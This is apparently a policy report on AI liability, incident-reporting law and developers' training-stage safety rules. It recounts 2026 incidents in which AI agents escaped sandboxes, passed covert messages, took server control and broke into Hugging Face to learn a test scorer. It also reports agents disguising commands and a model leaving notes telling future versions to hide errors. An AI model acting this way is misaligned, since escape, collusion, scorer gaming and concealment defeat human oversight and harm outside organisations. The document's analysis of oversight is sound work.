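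The victim would still face obstacles. Many American courts limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and how they would treat lost data is unsettled. The developer holds the logs of what happened, although a court can order it to hand them over once a case is under way. If thieves copied the weights and did nothing visible with them, outsiders might have no loss to sue over.

Product-liability law helps even less. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, but applies only to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

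### Consumer protection and securities law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel executives to testify and hand over documents, which could give federal officials their first detailed view of what happened inside the companies. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the White House task force considering how existing liability laws apply to AI.

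The FTC would probably find deception easier to prove than unfairness. If a company tells customers that it monitors every model during training and doesn't, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. The same might be true of a company that publicly signs the White House Accord and then ignores it. The commission would need to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers and mattered to them, which is harder when the promise is about a model they can't buy. An unfairness case would require actual or likely substantial injury to consumers, and the theft of Hugging Face's data may not clearly meet that standard.

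The FTC has forced companies to delete models. In 2021, the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete algorithms it had developed with users' photos. That remedy is more drastic than anything in SB 53, but the FTC doesn't approve training in advance, and it imposed the remedy after investigating data the company had already used.

Securities law protects investors by barring companies that sell shares, including private ones, from misleading buyers about important facts. A developer that hid a serious escape by one of its models while raising money would therefore take a legal risk. Companies listed on American stock exchanges must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material.

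Theft of a model's weights would probably count as a material incident at most listed developers. But the disclosure rule covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or information, so it may not apply if a model damages someone else's network and leaves its developer's systems intact. "Material" also means important to investors, and a near miss that alarms safety researchers may not affect a company's profits.

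### The three tests

| Instrument | Is it binding? | Does the developer have a duty before release? | What does an outsider see? | Can an outsider stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report training (2023–25) | It was, but Trump revoked it | Formerly, from planning onwards | Formerly, plans, security and test results | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not on developers | No | The model, if the developer offers it | No |
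| CAISI testing agreements | No legal duty to take part | No | The model, usually during evaluation | No |
| White House Accord | No | Only a promise, covering training and later stages | Internal controls, through an auditor the company hires | No |
| British AI Security Institute | No | No | Models that developers share | No |
| Chinese generative AI rules | Yes | Yes, on training data for public services | Security assessments and answers to inspectors | Yes for a public service, but not for excluded internal work |
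| Chinese research-ethics rules | Yes | Yes, for sensitive projects | Some projects, through expert review | Possibly |
| South Korean AI Basic Act | Yes | Yes, if the company provides the system | Results of risk management | The ministry can order a company to stop a violation |
| EU data protection | Yes | Yes, wherever personal data is involved | Whatever the regulator demands | Yes, for the personal data |
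| Copyright | Yes | Yes, mainly at data collection | Evidence in a lawsuit | A court can, for infringing copies |
| Computer-misuse law | Yes | Yes, not to break into other systems | Evidence after an intrusion | Mainly punishment afterwards |
| Negligence | Yes | Yes, to take reasonable care | Evidence in a lawsuit | Rarely before harm |
| Consumer protection | Yes | Yes, not to deceive or treat consumers unfairly | Documents and testimony in an investigation | Possibly, through an order after a violation |
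| Securities law | Yes | Yes, to avoid misleading investors | Material facts and incidents | No |

The voluntary schemes offer little for the developer's staff-only version of the model. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 are counted back from a planned release to partners, and this version has no such date. The general laws still apply, so the Irish regulator could ask which personal data went into the model, and a hospital could sue if the model damaged its computers. But none of these laws requires the developer to tell the US government that the model exists.

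## Did reporting laws cover the 2026 incidents with unreleased models?

Reporting laws mostly did not cover the 2026 incidents, in which models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing got into other organisations' computer systems. California had the only state reporting law in force that summer, and a state official concluded that even the most serious case, the break-in at Hugging Face, fell below the law's threshold. The EU's reporting duty may have applied, but only on a disputed reading of the AI Act.

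### The incidents at OpenAI

The first case to become public involved a model that OpenAI had trained to work on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared during limited internal use and that earlier tests had missed. In one internal test, the model was told to report its results only on Slack. It instead followed a benchmark's public instructions, got around the limits on its internet access and posted the results on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the model took about an hour to find a way out, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access to the model, added monitoring and later restored limited access. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 20 July, and Transformer reported that it had apparently happened at least ten weeks earlier, which would be by about 11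 May.

The Hugging Face case also goes back to May, when OpenAI was running reinforcement learning on research models that it never meant to release. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces it to tasks that agents couldn't complete without a file from the internet. On 12 May, one agent left a note on a shared internal server, asking whether any other agent had the file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the same server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access around that time.

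Another warning came on 27 June, when a security alert led staff to a hacking evaluation in which agents were exchanging messages and probing the network. The on-call team advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, before the leaders of the response knew how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed some signs and failed to act on others.

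Agents had internet access again by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. A research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent did most of this. Only a few employees used the prototype, and the company never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played a smaller part while running with reduced safeguards.

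OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files to one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to pass the hacking test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

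Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity. The staff connected this activity to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, and OpenAI told the company that day and the public on 21 July.

### Other incidents, and how long disclosure took

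Other cases came out over the following weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Meta had also publicised an incident. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May and that the company hadn't disclosed the incident. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access. The company made this public by 25 September, according to Press Trust of India, and halted work on its most capable models.

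| Incident | Stage | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Who noticed or revealed it first | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model posts results on GitHub | Internal use | By about 11 May | 20 July | OpenAI | California: no. EU: unlikely |
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet | Post-training | May | 5 August | OpenAI staff | California: probably not. EU: unlikely |
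| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | Unclear | May | 4 September | Reuters revealed it | California: no. EU: arguable |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Evaluation | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face | California: no, according to a state official. EU: arguable |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | Evaluation | From April | 30 July | Anthropic revealed it | California: no. EU: arguable |
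| OpenAI agent gets around internet limits | Training | 20 September | By 25 September | OpenAI | California: probably not. EU: unlikely |

The 5 August date is that of a conference talk at which OpenAI described the training incidents. Its detailed account came three weeks later.

### What counts as a critical safety incident?

California, New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition of a critical safety incident. Lawmakers first wrote a broader version, and two analyses by the California Assembly's privacy committee show what they changed. One describes the bill as it stood in July 2025 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025)), and the other as it stood in September, shortly before it became law (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection).

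| Category | Bill in July 2025 | Final law | Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights | Always reportable | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | No reported theft of weights and no injury |
| A catastrophic risk causes harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below either threshold |
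| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Reportable outside an evaluation designed to bring out this behaviour | The same, but it must also show materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

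The committee listed the move to actual harm among several changes made in response to the bill's opponents. Lawmakers also broadened one part of the definition by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. But the state would learn about an event that killed 50 people from the news, even if the developer didn't report it. Reports in the categories that lawmakers narrowed were the most likely to give the state new information.

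The change to the third category probably determined whether the Hugging Face intrusion had to be reported. An intrusion that exposed private data and forced the victim to contain it and replace stolen credentials could well count as damage to money or property. Under the final law, however, whether a developer must report a loss of control depends on which systems the model happens to reach. If the same mistakes by OpenAI had let the agents break into a hospital and a patient had been hurt, the company would have had 15 days to tell the state.

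The change to the first category matters most during training. If thieves copied the example developer's half-finished weights in February, the EU's Code would give the developer five days to report the theft, provided it had signed the Code. California would require a report only if someone were hurt, which might not happen until long after the theft.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

Only the fourth category leaves much room for argument in the Hugging Face case. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a July analysis from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined each of the category's elements and doubted that the incident met all of them.

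The model must first have used deception against its developer. Arnold and Llerena noted that the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything or had simply used every available means to finish their task. Wijk and colleagues later reported that agents had researched ways to alter or delete the records of their own work, because they wrongly believed the test's scorer would read those records. In about 7% of the records the reviewers evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale. This makes deception easier to argue than it was in July, though OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a test scorer, not the people supervising them.

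The deception must also take place outside an evaluation designed to bring it out. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to see whether models would deceive the company, and Arnold and Llerena think the incident arguably meets this requirement. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

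The exclusion better fits another case in KQED's report. A researcher testing an early Mythos model from Anthropic dared it to escape from a closed system and send a message. The model succeeded, then found its own route to the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape, so the exclusion might well apply to it if the model used deception. It is less clear whether the exclusion would also cover reaching the wider internet, which nobody had asked the model to do.

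Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to meet, because an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. One could argue that the incident still meets it, because the law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot". But the law doesn't specify how to measure an increase in risk, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether to report.

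Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that the definition is circular, because officials may need detailed information to decide whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous, and an incident report is supposed to provide that information. They would require companies to report events the government could learn from, including unexpected behaviour, new abilities in dangerous fields and security failures. They argue that this broad duty would place little burden on companies because the report is short, and that lawmakers could keep narrow definitions for more demanding disclosures.

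### California's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The office later said that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is sensible, because a state office with few AI specialists would struggle to handle notices about every stolen password. But a model attacking another company on its own is much rarer, and it is close to what the lawmakers who wrote SB 53 were worried about.

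Snow spoke 16 days before Wijk and colleagues published their finding about the disguised records. His office may have had information that the public lacked, and the new evidence might not have changed its view because the last element is so demanding. The timing still illustrates the circularity problem. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, a report would have been due by 4 August, when the outside review was still under way.

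A mandatory report would in any case have added little to OpenAI's public statement of 21 July, which already contained more than the law requires. SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. The last question matters because OpenAI later reported that it had seen similar behaviour about six weeks before the break-in.

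Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through California's reporting portal, according to the portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Hugging Face could have used it in July. Cal OES must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, and outsiders will rarely know about an incident that stays inside a company.

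Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. He has an interest in saying so, but the earlier bill would also have required outside audits. The state has other powers too, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack. It can go deeper than a report, but it began only after the incident was public.

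New York and Illinois would probably have reached the same result, since they use the same definition.

### Would the EU duty have applied?

The EU's duty to report serious incidents covers more kinds of harm than the American definition does. Under the Code of Practice, a serious cybersecurity breach counts even if nobody is hurt, and the break-in at Hugging Face looks like one. It is less clear whether the duty covered the models involved.

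The case for reporting is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI sells it and the developer's duties cover the whole lifecycle of a model on the market. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied private data. The research prototype did more of the damage, but OpenAI never planned to sell it. On a narrow reading of the AI Act, OpenAI could have to report GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack but not the prototype's leading role. That would be odd, and investigators could hardly explain one model's actions without the other's.

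OpenAI (2026) first called the prototype a "pre-release model" and added a week later that it was never intended for public release. This reassured most readers because it meant that no upcoming product had attacked anyone. It also weakened the argument that the EU AI Act covered the model.

The Commission official who said in October that the rules wouldn't be enforced during testing gave the Hugging Face incident as an example of when the Act would apply, because the models had left the test environment. By that reasoning, the German website incident is an even clearer example, since the damage occurred inside the EU. But both incidents happened before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines for breaking the rules.

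Counting five days from 20 July, a European report on the break-in would have been due on 25 July, after OpenAI had made its statement. A report on an earlier event might have made more difference. On 5 July, responders learned that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it didn't count, because the agents had harmed nobody outside the company and the visible result was an outage. A report filed on the deadline would also have given the AI Office only a day to react, and the office had no clear power to stop a test.

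### Did voluntary disclosure work?

Defenders of voluntary disclosure can point to how much OpenAI published. Its report ran to 37 pages and the outside review to 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also alerted the maker of the faulty server software on 6 July, before anyone outside the company knew of a problem, and gave the reviewers more than a thousand unedited records. Wijk and colleagues praised OpenAI's openness. No existing American law would have produced nearly as much information.

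A strict duty could do harm if companies responded by looking less carefully. Arnold and Llerena see a similar risk in the duty to summarise only completed risk assessments, and think minimum requirements would reduce that risk.

But the Hugging Face case is a weak test of whether companies will disclose what they could have hidden. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in the evidence, so they might well have identified OpenAI without its help. OpenAI disclosed its role eight days after the break-in ended. By contrast, the public waited 71 days to hear that agents had reached the internet during training in May, and OpenAI described this only after the break-in had prompted an investigation. At least 96 days passed before reporters told the public about the German website.

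Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI published the GitHub case the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face one, and described other failures of the same model that outsiders might never have discovered. Anthropic also disclosed its three cases itself, although the earliest was at least 91 days old by then. OpenAI disclosed the September incident within five days. It may have learned from the summer's incidents, or it may have moved faster because regulators and journalists were now watching.

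Delay matters because early reports could help prevent later incidents. If California's 15-day rule had covered near misses, and OpenAI had counted the 15 days from 26 May, it would have had to report to the state by 10 June, a month before the break-in. Officials couldn't have ordered the company to stop, but someone at OpenAI would have had to describe what the agents were doing and explain why it wasn't serious. The leaders who handled the crash in July might then have known about the messages before they let testing resume.

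OpenAI also limited the outside reviewers to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the training runs in which the behaviour had first appeared. It excluded the agents' later attack on its own systems and the company's response as well. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. They took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

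METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs had taught a model to misbehave, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In this case, OpenAI has answered that question only in its own report, which found that complex cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the prototype.

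Nobody knows how many incidents remain undisclosed. KQED raised the question in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly described containment failures. Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers may have described none because their models behave better or are better contained, because they monitor less closely, or because they choose not to disclose what they find. The known cases come mostly from companies that chose to publish, so they can't establish which explanation is right.

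A broader reporting law would reveal some of the hidden cases, but only those that a developer had noticed. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the company discovers an incident. OpenAI could not have reported how much cheating and unauthorised messages had increased in training until after the break-in, when it measured the increase by reviewing old records with monitoring tools it had improved for the purpose.

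## What do developers' own rules control during training?

Most of developers' own safety rules take effect when a model is about to be used or released. Only a few can delay training, and company executives decide when those apply. OpenAI and Anthropic did halt some training in 2026, usually after an incident. Both have promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and a team has already started at Anthropic.

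### How company frameworks work

In its safety framework, each company promises particular safeguards once tests show that a model has reached a set level of dangerous ability. The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. It rates a model "High" if the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. A High finding requires safeguards before release, and a Critical finding also requires them during development. Many findings require no new safeguards. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI tested two updated models at maximum reasoning effort, concluded that neither reached High for self-improvement, and launched them with the safeguards it already used for GPT-5.6, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Update*.

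Google DeepMind sets Critical Capability Levels and, below them, alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the company's response plan (*All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, 2025).

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff assesses the model and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. A committee of the board can reverse it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. High-risk cases went to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in it.

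None of these arrangements gives a regulator a vote. All three companies have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which, as Kodama and Chen note, requires them to keep their risk staff independent and properly resourced, though those staff still work for the company whose models they judge.

### Rules for training and rules for release

Early frameworks included more about stopping training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three developers' policies set conditions for halting development as well as deployment, and typically called for tests during training. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had separate thresholds for deployment and further training. Mowshowitz welcomed this in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the framework also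 required tests for dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute (raw compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) doubled. Testers would first fine-tune each snapshot of the model to bring out its abilities.

In the example run, suppose the developer first tests the model at 10^25 FLOP, on 3 January. The computation used doubles on 6, 12 and 24 January and again on 17 February, when it reaches 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The run ends before the next doubling, at 3.2 × 10^26, so the rule would require no test during the last 42 days of pre-training, when nearly half of the computation takes place. A rule based on dates could require tests in that period, but each extra test takes chips and staff away from the run.

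OpenAI's 2025 rules cover models the company plans to release. They also cover agents used only by its staff, if those agents substantially advance what AI can do. Google DeepMind reviews the safety of a model that has reached a critical level of capability before releasing it. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. Even for internal use, both companies' rules allow them to finish building the model first.

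Anthropic once had the clearest promise to stop, a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies mainly on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe its planned safety work.

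A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals continue, the least careful company may end up with the most capable model. But the new condition is hard to apply. A rival's strongest model may be unreleased, so Anthropic can't easily tell whether it has a significant lead, and a company that isn't sure can assume it has none and continue training. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

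California can fine a large developer for breaking its published framework, so it matters which document counts as that framework. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how it complies with SB 53 and the EU's Code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and says it includes internal practices beyond what the law requires. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is narrower and applies its risk process to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. If OpenAI broke a promise about training that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that the state had nothing to enforce.

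### Safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that a safety case should come before it continues frontier reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long used safety cases in safety-critical industries.

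A safety case starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. OpenAI has asked the research organisation Apollo Research to assess four claims that could form part of one: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If the evidence for one claim is poor, the company has to find better evidence or be less confident in the main claim. The first claim already looks difficult to support, because while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, the model began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reported.

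The main advantage of a safety case is that it shifts the burden of proof. Under a threshold, training continues unless a test finds something dangerous, so a weak test makes it easier to continue. A developer that needs a safety case has to stop if it can't show that continuing is safe. The FDA's power to halt a drug trial for lack of information works similarly.

But the method is harder to use on a model that is still changing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI in which, as reinforcement learning progressed, models increasingly favoured satisfying the grader over doing what users had asked. An argument that was sound in the first week of a run could be wrong by the fourth, so the developer would have to keep updating it.

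The value of a safety case also depends on who has to accept it. The operator of a British offshore oil platform can't start production until a regulator has accepted its safety case. If OpenAI's managers both commission a safety case and accept it, the main benefit is that staff have to write down their assumptions, which colleagues and evaluators can then challenge.

### What the companies stopped in 2026

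The companies themselves decided on every one of these interruptions:

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff access to the model that posted results on GitHub | Until OpenAI had improved its safeguards |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
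| Anthropic | External hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended when reported in late September |
| Anthropic | The start of its next pre-training run | From November 2026 to January 2027 |

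OpenAI's August pauses followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios reported the pauses in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and OpenAI gave the restart date in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic described its measures on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Training environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks during reinforcement learning.

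OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October after pausing them in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and barred internet access during training. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites depend on, so the exercise also helped people outside the company.

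The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had described other weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

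Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision protected customers, but it didn't by itself prevent OpenAI from training the model further or letting staff use it with the wider access that internal models often have.

Anthropic's delay is the only entry that clearly concerns pre-training, and it postponed a run that hadn't begun. In *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson cited the delay and said that the company's responsibility "starts in training". The other interruptions mostly affected reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use, where the summer's incidents had happened. They show that a developer can stop these activities within days, but they are much weaker evidence of what a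 company would do if a test halfway through an expensive pre-training run gave a worrying result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for its competitors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

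Developers used to give outside evaluators a nearly finished model to test for a few weeks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a broader role, in which evaluators observe models during training, follow the company's decisions and speak directly to employees. This access could let them check whether a company is keeping its promises, which a test of the finished model can't show.

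Anthropic had begun giving METR, an outside evaluator, "employee-like access" by 15 October, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. METR can object to the redactions in public without revealing what the company removed.

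Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's partnership with Accenture, a consulting firm, is at an early stage.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints (saved snapshots from a training run), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Six people from Apollo will spend four months on the claims about subversion, though Apollo hadn't announced a start date. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests for post-training, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment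 Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training and report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings.

This gives outsiders an unusually close view of post-training. But Altman had also spoken of "employee-like access", and the actual access is narrower than that suggested. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, who said none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack and only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation.

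Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* links the programme instead to the White House Accord, which Google has also signed. The Accord promises an outside auditor,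 which is less than a team working inside the company.

Funding and business ties complicate the evaluators' independence. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a company while doing other significant business with it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

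### Can developers be trusted to judge their own training?

The best argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they know their systems and can act immediately on what they see. OpenAI could pause its training, attack its own defences and repair them within 11 days. No agency has the staff or access to do this, and an inspector who arrived on 20 September might have needed most of those 11 days to learn how the sandboxes worked.

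The companies also accepted setbacks to their work. In the example, an 11-day pause would take up 18% of the 61 days the developer has for post-training and evaluation. After OpenAI withdrew the model that had posted on GitHub, Transformer reported that an OpenAI employee called it a "well loved system" and said losing it had slowed the company's work. A spokesperson told Mills that OpenAI has since adopted safety requirements that could delay future releases.

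But knowing a system well doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchange forbidden messages before July but still let the hacking evaluation resume four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The company made its largest changes after outsiders had been harmed. In November, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the claim.

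Developers can also change a rule when it becomes inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the safety level above ASL-3, its third AI Safety Level, before it had a model that needed ASL-3 protection. In May 2025 it released such a model, Claude Opus 4, without having fully defined the next level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. By then, Anthropic had defined the abilities that would require the next level, but not the detailed warning tests it had also promised. It disclosed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, but not explicitly in its main list of revisions.

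Some revisions are sensible, but the company has a financial interest in the outcome and needs nobody's consent. Outsiders can't tell whether its reasons for dropping a promise are good without seeing the evidence that executives saw. METR's access at Anthropic could help with this if evaluators can report on decisions to change the rules as well as on the models. Amodei doesn't think voluntary measures are enough, and in June he argued that a government agency should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

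The three tests give these results for the companies' own rules and for the evaluators they have invited:

| Stage | Has the developer made a promise? | What can outsiders see? | Can they stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Little that is specific to this stage | Some training data, for certain evaluators | No |
| Pre-training | Yes: security for weights and, at OpenAI, safeguards if a model is Critical | Potentially a lot for METR at Anthropic; less clear at OpenAI | No |
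| Post-training | Yes, and OpenAI has proposed a safety case | Checkpoints and training records | No |
| Evaluation | Yes: tests for dangerous abilities | Test results, and the chance to run further tests | No |
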